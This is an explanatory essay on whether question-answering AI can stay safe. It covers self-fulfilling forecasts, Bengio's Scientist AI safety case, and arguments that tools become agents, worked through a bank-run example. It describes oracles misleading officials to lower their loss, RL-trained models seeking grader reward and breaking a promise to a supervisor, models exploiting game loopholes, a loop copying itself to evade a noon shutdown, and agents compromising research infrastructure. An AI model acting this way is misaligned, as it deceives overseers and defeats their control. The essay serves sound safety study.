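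The officials could instead ask how likely the bank is to survive under each plan they might adopt. Their choice of plan is then part of the question, so the forecast can't come true merely by changing that choice. But the oracle now has a reason to mislead them about the plans. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), adapted here to the bank. Plan A has a 50% chance of saving the bank, and plan B has a 25% chance. If the oracle reports both honestly, the officials choose A, and the oracle's expected logarithmic loss is 0.69. If it says that A has only a 20% chance, they choose B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the oracle's expected loss falls to 0.56. The officials never try A, so they can't find out that its forecast was false.

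Hudson proposes asking two oracles and scoring each by how much it beats the other. Steering the officials towards a predictable plan then no longer helps an oracle, because it improves both scores equally. The officials go by the more favourable report on each plan, so if one oracle understates how good plan A is, the other can report the truth, and the officials will choose A and find out who was right. Hudson proves that honest reports about the best plan are the only stable outcome under this scoring, and found in toy experiments that this training can remove manipulation that a model has already learned. The main proofs assume that both oracles know the true chances and act only to raise their scores. The officials would also have to keep the forecasts private, because depositors who read them would react to the forecasts as well as to the chosen plan.

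### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is false for anyone reading it. Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people and tries to remove the oracle's choice between forecasts by having it report a set of probabilities that a fixed rule determines.

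The rule starts with what would happen if the oracle gave no answer, which for the nervous bank is a 60% chance of failure. It then adds what would happen if the oracle announced 60%, which is a 99% chance. It keeps adding the result of every narrower answer a reader could take from the set, until nothing new appears. If the oracle reports ranges, the answer here is "60% to 99%". Whichever part of that range depositors believe, the true chance will lie within the full range. Heitzig proves that a smallest set of this kind always exists, so the oracle has nothing left to choose.

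The drawback is that the answer is vaguer, and sometimes odd. In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would come true if announced. With no announcement, the chance is 40%. The smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with some separate points up to 40%, and leaves out both hopeful forecasts, 80% and 90%. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast gives 10% to 90%, which is of little use to her. The oracle must also estimate how people would react to answers it never gives, and Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this.

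The rule doesn't help the bank with nervous depositors either. Depositors who read "60% to 99%" will rush to withdraw their money, although a forecast of 2% would have been just as accurate and would have kept them calm.

### Letting separate code choose

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI without goals of its own, which would announce 2% here. Part of the design divides the work between a predictor and a scaffold. The predictor learns from a fixed collection of past data, so the results of its announcements never reward it during training. It treats an announcement as an action with effects, and answers questions such as "how likely is the bank to fail if this system announces 2%?" The scaffold looks for forecasts that would still be accurate once announced, and here it finds 2% and 99%. It chooses between them by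 written criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted chance of harm. If no forecast meets this test, it can release the one that comes closest.

The scaffold can also withhold an answer that looks too dangerous, which leaves the officials without a forecast. Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the cautious option, and say that cases where silence carries risks need separate analysis. The nervous bank is one such case, because it has a 60% chance of failing if the system stays silent. The design also needs a predictor that can accurately model how the public reacts to forecasts. If depositors have stopped believing reassuring announcements, a run may follow a forecast of 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data, though those results may not show how people would react in a national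 panic.

None of these designs stops an oracle from influencing people, and Heitzig argues that none should, because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced. If the officials read "60%" in private and guarantee all deposits, the bank will probably survive, and the forecast will have been useful because it helped prevent the failure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about warnings in general. The counterfactual oracle's answer suits this purpose because the officials want to know what will happen if they do nothing, but it doesn't tell them what will happen after they act.

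If either of two forecasts would come true once published, somebody has to decide which to announce. The 2012 case for oracles relied on the idea that people with different values can all want the same accurate answers. Here depositors would want the oracle to announce 2%, and an investor who had bet against the bank's shares would want 99%. A scaffold that chooses the less harmful forecast needs a definition of harm, and the depositors and the investor would not agree on one.

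## Whether a system can answer well without goals of its own

In the bank run example, an oracle that minimises its expected loss announces 99%, because that forecast makes the outcome easiest to predict. A system that wasn't trying to improve its score would have no reason to prefer that forecast to 2%. But answering hard questions well may require something like goals, and people have disagreed about this since at least 2012.

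### Karnofsky's tools and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that good answers don't require goals. He did so in a critique of the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, and the discussion post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. In outline, the argument runs:

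1. A planning program works out which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data, and then does something with the result.
2. Programmers can write these two steps separately.
3. They can therefore make the program display its result, along with alternatives and likely side effects, instead of carrying it out.
4. Such a program has no instruction to bring about any outcome, and deceiving the user would only make sense as a means to some outcome.
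5. Its answers may therefore be wrong, but it has no reason to make them misleading.

Karnofsky thought a tool differed from an oracle because it would want nothing. Other writers at the time described an oracle as either a hostile agent in a box or an agent carefully designed to want to be helpful. If the ministry's tool needed more data about the bank, it would display a proposal for collecting the data, and the officials would decide. Karnofsky was not highly confident that all intelligence divides into these steps, but he pointed out that nearly all existing software worked this way.

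Yudkowsky had already objected to a similar idea in an essay that Karnofsky quoted, writing that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". His reply to Karnofsky developed the point:

1. No planner can examine every possible plan, so a very capable one must search selectively, and to outdo people it must invent new ways of searching.
2. A selective search needs a standard for which ideas are worth pursuing, and the plan it finds depends on that standard and on the shortcuts it takes.
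3. Displaying the plan takes another search. A superhuman plan is too complicated to show in full, so the system has to choose among explanations, presumably by predicting their effect on the reader.
4. A powerful search can meet almost any standard for explanations in ways that nobody intended.
5. Building a system that only displays plans therefore doesn't spare its developers the work of specifying exactly what they want.

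Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard planning can be. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that improved on this would have to do original research.

Yudkowsky's worry about explanations also applies to the bank. If the system chooses whichever explanation will prove most accurate, it might tell the officials that nothing can save the bank, and they would make this true by giving up. If it instead chooses whichever explanation leads to the best result for depositors, it might tell the officials something false that gets them to do the right thing. Yudkowsky allowed that Karnofsky's proposal could still turn out to be the best one, but he denied that it was obviously safe or that it needed less expertise.

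He seems right that a good planner needs a powerful search and a standard to guide it, but the standard need not concern anything that happens after the system answers. A chess program searches millions of positions and judges them by a strict measure that doesn't refer to the person at the keyboard. The danger begins when the measure includes the reader's reaction. That is harder to avoid when planning a bank rescue, because whether a rescue works depends partly on what officials and depositors believe. A commenter on Karnofsky's argument noticed a related ambiguity. The program could predict what would happen if people carried out a plan, or what would happen if it recommended the plan, and these can be very different.

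Karnofsky's argument also assumes that programmers write the planning step and the display step. Developers of current models instead adjust billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can identify where planning stops and display begins. Whether such a system has goals depends on what its training produces.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

The most detailed proposal for training a system without goals is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helps lead. Bengio and other researchers set out the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A formal safety case for the system's predictor followed in July 2026. Bengio and colleagues pair the predictor with a scaffold to handle self-fulfilling forecasts.

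LawZero describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on what a system can do, how far it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. The 2012 controls on oracles restrict what a system can do. Scientist AI is also meant to keep goals from forming during training, without restricting intelligence.

Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted goals to two features of current training, both of which their proposed design replaces. Models first learn to imitate human writing, which reflects human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the models for answers that people approve of.

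Software first sorts every record in the system's data into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs that somebody has run, and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as something a named source said at a certain time. If a bank's chief executive announces that the bank is solvent, the data will contain "the chief executive said on 3 March that the bank is solvent" rather than "the bank is solvent". The first statement is true even if the bank is bankrupt. The system must then treat the truth of the claim as an unknown that may help explain why the executive made it.

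Suppose, for example, that 90% of such banks are solvent, executives of solvent banks always announce it, and executives of insolvent banks announce that they are solvent 80% of the time. A system that imitates executives will say "solvent" 98% of the time. But after an announcement, the chance that the bank is solvent is 0.90/0.98, or about 92%. Sorting the data should also keep the system from picking up the motives of the people who wrote it. The system would treat a letter in which somebody begs to stay alive as evidence about the writer, not as a pattern to copy.

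Developers then train the predictor to give the probabilities that the data support. They start from a **prior**, which spreads probability broadly over possible causal explanations of the world and gives more weight to shorter ones. Updating the prior on the data by the rules of probability gives the **posterior**. For a given prior and data, each question has one correct probability, regardless of what anyone would like to hear. Nobody can compute it exactly, so the predictor approximates it. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might matter, such as "the bank has hidden losses on property loans". The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and averages over them. An answer can be honest in this sense and still be wrong if the data are misleading or too few.

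Training must also never reward a prediction for its effects. The predictor may learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own announcements, but developers may not reward, rank or select any version of it because of what happened after it answered. They therefore can't train it on users' approval or keep whichever version made the most accurate published forecasts. If a bank fails after a forecast, the failure can enter a later training run only as one more record to explain. The rule doesn't bind customers, who can still choose between vendors by their published track records.

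Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance and define it by symmetry. Imagine that published forecasts can nudge a share index, which starts at 0 and otherwise moves up or down one point a day by chance. Swapping the labels "rise" and "fall" for all future moves would leave the past and the prior unchanged. A predictor unaffected by this swap can't steer the index towards +5 from every starting point, because the relabelled predictor would steer it towards −5, and the two must be identical. It could still steer the index towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also require symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained predictor will always make some asymmetric errors.

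The last part of the design is a guardrail that withholds risky answers. Designers specify a harm, such as a nationwide bank run. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the predictor estimate the probability of that harm with and without the answer's release. It then compares the log-odds of the two estimates, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). An answer that would raise the chance of a nationwide run from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.70, so with a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold would withhold it from the officials. Because the predictor checks its own answers, dangerous ones would get through if it underestimated the harm.

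### The bound on dangerous predictors

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces such a predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The limit applies to the whole period of use. The theorem states that

chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

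Both quantities depend on sorting all possible predictors into bands by their total departure from the posterior. **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictor's settings are still random. **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If no band starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

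The proof is short. At every step of training, the predictor is in some band. Within each band, the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands is too. The difficult part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users over 100 critical replies each, it would have to pass 10,000 harmful replies as safe. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10 to the power of −20,000.

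This number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the informal case for a tiny R_shell depends heavily on errors not having a common cause, and errors in a single system often do. A predictor with one false belief, say that flattery never hurts anyone, could misjudge thousands of replies. If one predictor in 100 held that belief, the dangerous share could be as high as 1%. An appendix to the paper includes a similar caveat, that the rarity can collapse if the dangerous errors are of a kind that training barely penalises.

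The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in training rewards a predictor for being dangerous, so any increase in the dangerous share would have to come from accidental correlations. Nobody can compute C_bad or R_shell directly. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. Random parameter settings almost never produce an accurate predictor, so the low-loss bands, which matter most in practice, are the hardest to sample.

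| Part of the safety case | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound follows from C_bad and R_shell | Proved |
| The exact posterior has consequence invariance | Proved |
| C_bad and R_shell are small for the harms that matter | Argued informally |
| With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior | Assumed |
| The predictor reads factual questions as people mean them | Assumed, with proposed tests |
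| Even the exact posterior is safe enough behind the guardrail | Assumed |

The last assumption is stronger than it looks, because the guardrail checks answers one at a time. Ten answers that each raised the log-odds of a nationwide run by 0.4 would all pass a threshold of 0.5. If their effects added up, they would raise the chance of a run from 1% to about 36%. The paper leaves it to the designers of each system to show that this can't happen.

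A weaker result does not require C_bad to be small. With unlimited computing power, the predictor becomes the posterior and is then safe if the last assumption holds. This does not show that any predictor developers could train would be safe.

The safety case also doesn't cover misuse, malicious queries, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or data that somebody has rigged. It excludes agents that people build on top of a predictor and interactions among several predictors. It only partly addresses the problem of knowledge that a system has but doesn't express. And because the theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimates, it gives no protection against hazards that don't show up in the data. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as resting on assumptions and "not an absolute guarantee".

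At best, then, the theorem would cover a predictor that estimates whether the bank will fail, but not an agent that consults the predictor and then moves the money. There is also no system yet to apply the theorem to. The paper sets requirements for the sorting software but gives no finished method, and it reports no experiment showing that such a predictor would match current models.

### Critics of Scientist AI

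A commenter on a summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems, because an AI that only grades chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody labels its outputs "moves". This is true of how people use a system, and the paper acknowledges it, warning that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do next and feeding back the results. The objection is weaker against the claim about training, because connecting a move-grader to a board lets it act without giving it a reason to resist being shut down.

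The same commenter raised a harder problem. Several theories of the world might fit all the data, each with its own consistent set of answers, and a superintelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing. The 2026 design partly addresses this, because the posterior averages over theories instead of choosing one. If two equally well-supported theories put the chance of the bank's failure at 10% and 50%, the answer is 30%. But a real predictor only approximates the posterior, and training may barely penalize a slanted answer when data are scarce. C_bad and R_shell are supposed to limit how often such slants add up to something dangerous, so the objection is a reason to doubt that they are small.

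Another commenter, who said the paper's arguments were Bengio's and offered a different defence, described a spectrum of training methods. At one end is a system trained for years to raise a company's share price, which would almost certainly become a powerful agent. Current language models are some way from that end, because their training rewards outcomes over shorter periods, with fewer real-world events between the output and the reward. At the other end are systems whose training scores the answer itself and ignores what it causes. On this view, some training pushes systems towards goals much more strongly than other training does. That claim is more modest than the theorem's and easier to believe, but it doesn't quantify the remaining risk.

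*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also objects that a truthful answer to "how can cancer be cured?" might be a list of steps that includes building an agent. The guardrail could block that answer only if the designers had counted such an agent as a harm and the predictor detected the risk.

The other objection is that nobody can learn causes just by watching. Records alone may not show whether withdrawals make banks fail or failing banks prompt withdrawals. A reader replied that causes generally come before effects and that what people say about causes is usually right. The critic answered that a system relying on this would be indexing human knowledge, not doing science.

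The data can include experiments that people have already run, which weakens the objection. The scaffold can also run searches and simulations and pass the results to the predictor. But somebody still has to choose the experiments, and possibly nobody has tested how depositors respond to a new kind of guarantee. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* predicts that laboratories whose systems can explore for themselves will stay ahead.

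Scientist AI in effect accepts Yudkowsky's point that good answers require a search and a standard. Its standard is how well an explanation fits a fixed set of records, which doesn't involve the reader. This works best when the answer is a probability. The predictor could estimate the bank's chance of survival under any rescue plan the officials proposed, but something else would have to devise the plans. If that component searched for plans using their predicted results, Yudkowsky's worries would apply to it, and the safety of the advice would depend on the guardrail and on whoever wrote the scaffold's criteria.

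### What models trained on rewards have learned

The case for Scientist AI assumes that rewarding a system for results can give it aims that nobody chose. Experiments in 2026 tested this on models trained by **reinforcement learning**, in which a model attempts tasks, a program called the grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of data suggested that a grader was rewarding even numbers.

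When a grader rewards the right thing, a model whose goal is to please the grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do the task, so reward-seeking is usually invisible. To tell the two apart, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training them on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders prefer one style of computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the first style than the second copy does. To take invented figures, if the first copy used it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored its grader and followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

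Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over training. The gaps stayed small when the documents set users, leadership and a fictional EU law against one another, with no grader involved.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finished tasks. This belief affected the early version much less. A ministry that tested a model like the late version for honesty might therefore learn only that the model had worked out what the test rewarded.

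The measurement also gave the expected results on models whose dispositions the researchers already knew. One open model's grader gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points after training designed to make it cheat for reward.

The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project from a training course, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

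*Physics of RL* suggests one reason why models might differ. In its toy model, reward-seeking starts out rare and competes with habits that each work on only some tasks. As the tasks become more varied, a strategy that works on all of them gains an advantage and can take over even if it was very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. Researchers can use it to test explanations like this one quantitatively. Nobody has shown that task variety explains the difference between o3 and Olmo.

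What a model learns also depends on what its training rewards. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained on four games with hidden loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes. But OpenAI found that adding a small amount of training on beneficial traits made models more truthful and less prone to cheating, even on kinds of tasks the added training had not included. This counts against the view that reinforcement learning inevitably corrupts a system. Some of the improvement could come from models learning what evaluators like to see, although the trained models were also harder to push towards harmful behaviour.

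This evidence supports the diagnosis behind Scientist AI more than the remedy. The most relevant comparison is between early and late versions of o3, because the early version had received less reinforcement learning and was less geared toward satisfying its grader. But a small grader gap doesn't mean that a system has no goals. The early version could have picked up other aims from imitating people, and this measurement would not detect them.

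The toy model also shows why C_bad matters so much. Reinforcement learning can greatly multiply a rare trait if the trait earns reward. Scientist AI is also trained on a score, so whatever improves its fit to the data will spread. If the sorting software filed a bank's false accounts as measurements, a predictor could improve its score by repeating them. This is a milder fault than seeking approval, because the predictor's answers can't change the records, but the ministry would still get a wrong forecast.

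A more direct test, which Bengio and colleagues suggest, is to train an existing language model further with their method and their sorted data and see whether it becomes safer and more accurate. Researchers could also train a second copy with ordinary reinforcement learning and measure the grader gap in both. But both copies would keep whatever aims the original model had absorbed from human writing, so the test could not show whether a system built entirely on the new method would be free of them. Partly for that reason, the full design does not start from a language model, so finding out would require training a very large predictor from scratch.

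## Why systems that answer are turned into systems that act

Even if someone trained such a predictor and it had no goals at all, a customer could still turn it into an agent by writing a little code around it, called a scaffold. Karnofsky's tool would become an agent if its program carried out the best action instead of displaying it, and a scaffold can add that step without changing the model.

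### The loop

Suppose the finance ministry has an accurate oracle with no goals, and an engineer there writes a short program that does the following:

1. It sends the oracle a record of everything done so far and asks, "Which single action would now make the bank most likely to survive?"
2. The oracle answers, for example, "Offer the largest bondholder 80% of what the bank owes."
3. The program sends the offer.
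4. It adds the bondholder's reply to the record.
5. It goes back to step 1, and stops when the bank is safe or an official ends the run.

Bostrom's clerk asks an oracle what to do next and then does it. A program can do the same thing faster. At ten minutes per step, the clerk completes 48 steps in an eight-hour day, while a program that takes five seconds per step completes 17,280 in 24 hours. Some of the oracle's safety properties remain when a program carries out its answers.

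| Property of the oracle | Does it survive in the loop? |
|---|---|
| It can't reach accounts or networks | No. The program reaches them for it |
| A person sees each answer before it takes effect | No, unless the program waits for approval |
| It forgets everything between questions | No. The record does the work of a memory |
| It can give only answers from a short list | Yes, as a list of permitted actions, though small actions can add up |
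| Training never rewarded it for the effects of its answers | Yes |
| Each answer is as accurate as before | Yes, but a wrong answer is now a wrong action |
| People can switch it off | Yes, until some action in the loop prevents it |

The oracle's training now protects the ministry less, because the goal is in the question. Suppose an auditor plans to shut the program down at noon, and the bank is more likely to survive if the program keeps running. At 11:55, the accurate answer may be to copy the program to another server. So the argument that agents tend to protect their access can apply to the loop even if the oracle inside it has no goal of staying on. A guardrail like the one in Scientist AI could block that answer, but only if its designers had counted evading a shutdown as a harm.

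The loop has advantages over a model that developers trained to act from the start. Its goal is a sentence that officials can read and rewrite, and the record shows them every question and answer.

### Gwern's two arguments

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that tools will lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As engineers speed up one part of a process, the other parts take up a larger share of the total time. Suppose each step of the rescue takes ten minutes, nine for the system's analysis and one for an official's approval. Dropping the approval would save 10% of the time. Now suppose the system becomes 100 times faster. A step takes 1.09 minutes, approval accounts for 92% of that, and dropping it would make the rescue about twelve times as fast. The faster the system gets, the larger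 the share of time saved by dropping the approval.

Having a person make the final decision can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Chess suits this argument unusually well because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, whereas an official who vetoes a rescue plan may be correcting the plan's aim.

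Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because choosing what to compute or observe is itself an action. Suppose a bank began falsifying its daily accounts at some point in the last 1,000 days. An auditor who must choose in advance which days to check has to check nearly all of them to be sure of finding when it started, but one who chooses each day after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and needs about ten checks. Gwern cites similar gains in statistics, such as medical trials that stop early once the answer is clear, and in neural networks that learn which parts of an input to focus on. There is also a short proof that an agent need never do worse than a tool, since it can always decline to act, though Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when declining is better.

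The proof covers only performance, not safety. Most of the examples also require little power. The auditor has to choose which accounts to read but doesn't need to move any money. The proof is therefore a good argument for letting a system plan its own analysis, but a much weaker one for giving it payment credentials. The argument for letting it act is stronger where reading isn't enough. For example, if nobody knows how depositors would react to a new kind of guarantee, the quickest way to find out may be to offer it to some of them.

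### Advice to put the adviser in charge

An adviser might also recommend the change itself. Stuart Armstrong, one of the writers of the 2012 oracle paper, makes this argument in *Tools want to become agents*:

1. Somebody asks a system for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have.
2. The best plans make full use of the most effective resources.
3. A very capable system is itself one of those resources, and probably the most effective.
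4. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the system into an agent with that goal.

The plan might not openly call for turning the system into an agent. It could do so as a side effect of something complicated, or it could lead people to consult the system constantly and always do what it recommends.

Suppose the bank has a 70% chance of surviving if officials carry out the rescue and an 85% chance if the system does. If the ministry has asked for the best chance of survival, even an honest adviser will recommend letting the system do it. The officials can rule this out by asking for the best plan that their own staff can carry out. But a good rescue depends on what creditors do next, so the best such plan may require them to consult the system every ten minutes, which would recreate the loop with an official relaying the messages.

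One reader of Armstrong's post thought the scenario too vague to be useful, and Armstrong agreed that the real question was how far a toy example applies to the real world. Another argued that a tool with a finite task, such as making a million paperclips and then stopping, would not create an agent that never stops. Armstrong answered that a system can stop after suggesting one plan, and that plan can still be to build an agent. The same reader pointed out that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when somebody asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. That seems fair for narrow questions. Armstrong's argument is strongest for broad goals in situations that keep changing, such as a bank run.

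In a further comment, someone asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This has turned out to describe recent history better. Companies built scaffolds around chat models because they wanted agents, and no model needed to persuade them.

### Competition

Even a ministry that would rather keep a person at each step may find it hard to do so if others don't. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies make their systems agentic because users want that and investors are excited by it. Genewein and colleagues add that as AI gets cheaper, the tasks that still need humans become economic bottlenecks, which raises the pressure to automate them. Gwern points out that if a human overseer accounts for half of a high-speed trading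 firm's delay, speeding up everything else can never make the firm more than twice as fast. Gwern also describes American military officials who insisted that they would never use fully autonomous weapons, but by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, thinks the pressure to let systems act is real but limited to what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. People have more time for strategic decisions, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for them to choose from. A strategy that people approved in advance can include very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does. On this view, the ministry could decide on Monday which depositors to protect and let the system make the payments at three in the morning.

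This seems right about formal authority, which senior officials will probably keep. It is less convincing about real authority. Drexler suggests that a decision maker in a hurry could scan a menu of options and make a "gut choice", but somebody who can't assess the options contributes little by picking one. The line between tactics and strategy can also move. If the bondholders negotiate through agents that reply in seconds, a negotiation that used to take a week becomes a tactical matter, and the ministry has to automate its side or accept worse terms.

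Companies sometimes accept delays even in a very competitive industry. In July 2026 OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release stayed on hold for two weeks. But a two-week pause after a break-in is a much smaller sacrifice than permanently keeping a person at every step.

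### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler also doubts that anyone needs a single, general agent. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job. He argues that people value AI for the services it provides, and that no single service needs every ability. The collection could also take on new kinds of work, as a general system would, because developing a new service is itself a job that AI systems can do without any of them having an open-ended goal or modifying itself. The collection could then be as capable as any agent.

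For the bank, one service might estimate the losses, another draft terms for creditors, a third check the draft for flaws, and a fourth make payments up to a fixed limit. Officials could test each service separately and compare rival versions. The payment service would still be an agent in the ordinary sense, since it acts in the world, but Drexler sees no need for an agent that improves itself and pursues broad goals of its own.

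He concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also expects the same services to make dangerous agents easier to build, so somebody will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. He wants more research on whether interacting services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. If an engineer connected the ministry's four services with the loop, the result would be a case for such research.

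Developers have mostly not followed Drexler's approach so far. They train general models and use them for nearly everything, so the scaffold and its permissions limit each job, though the model underneath could do far more. This shows only that companies found the general model easier to build or sell, and narrower services might still be able to match a general agent.

### Knowledge that people can use

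If most of AI's value lies in knowledge, people could take the knowledge and act on it themselves. Mathematics is the best example. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model as documents that anyone could study. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others, and the delay did no harm. Drexler points out that medical research is similar, because law and institutional rules already require people to oversee tests on patients.

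Gwern answers that people rarely want advice for its own sake; they want the result it helps them get. Which of them is right seems to depend on how quickly the knowledge goes out of date. A proof stays true however long people take to read it, and a promising drug will still be promising in a month. A forecast of which depositors will withdraw their money in the next hour is worthless by the time a committee has met. The ministry could therefore get most of the value from an adviser when designing a deposit insurance scheme, but much less during a bank run.

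### Limits by law or agreement

Governments could also forbid some kinds of autonomy, or competitors could agree to forgo them. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. An agreement would ease competitive pressure if every serious rival joined and could check that the others complied.

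The most prominent recent proposals concern the speed of AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Decoder. Neither proposal would settle how much a finished system may do on its own.

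A rule about autonomy would be hard to write because the loop is ordinary code that any customer can put around a model sold as an adviser. Even if a law required human approval of each step, an official could approve every step without reading it. Limits on access look easier to enforce. For example, a payment network could refuse any transfer above a certain size unless two named people had signed it, whatever software prepared it.

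### How quickly it happened

Karnofsky thought people should picture very capable AI as a tool by default. The chat models of 2023 and 2024 fitted that picture fairly well, but companies turned them into agents within about two years. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce.

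He was slightly early, judging by how OpenAI's own staff used agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Through August 2025, Codex, the company's agent, accounted for less than 10% of the average employee's tokens. The average engineer had moved most of their use to Codex by December, and the legal, finance and recruiting departments followed around April 2026. By June, Codex accounted for more than 85% of the average employee's output tokens. These shares overstate the change somewhat, because an agent working for an hour produces far more text than a chat does.

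OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may come from people learning what to delegate. The figures also leave out work that nobody tried to delegate.

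In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. No part of the work that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

Companies can therefore gain a lot from agents before they remove people altogether. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's benchmark results on tasks with clear goals were improving about 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

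### Where human review still adds value

Forecasts that agents would spread have been more accurate than the claim that people no longer add anything. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Over an earlier six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to intervene at least once, according to *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (eWeek).

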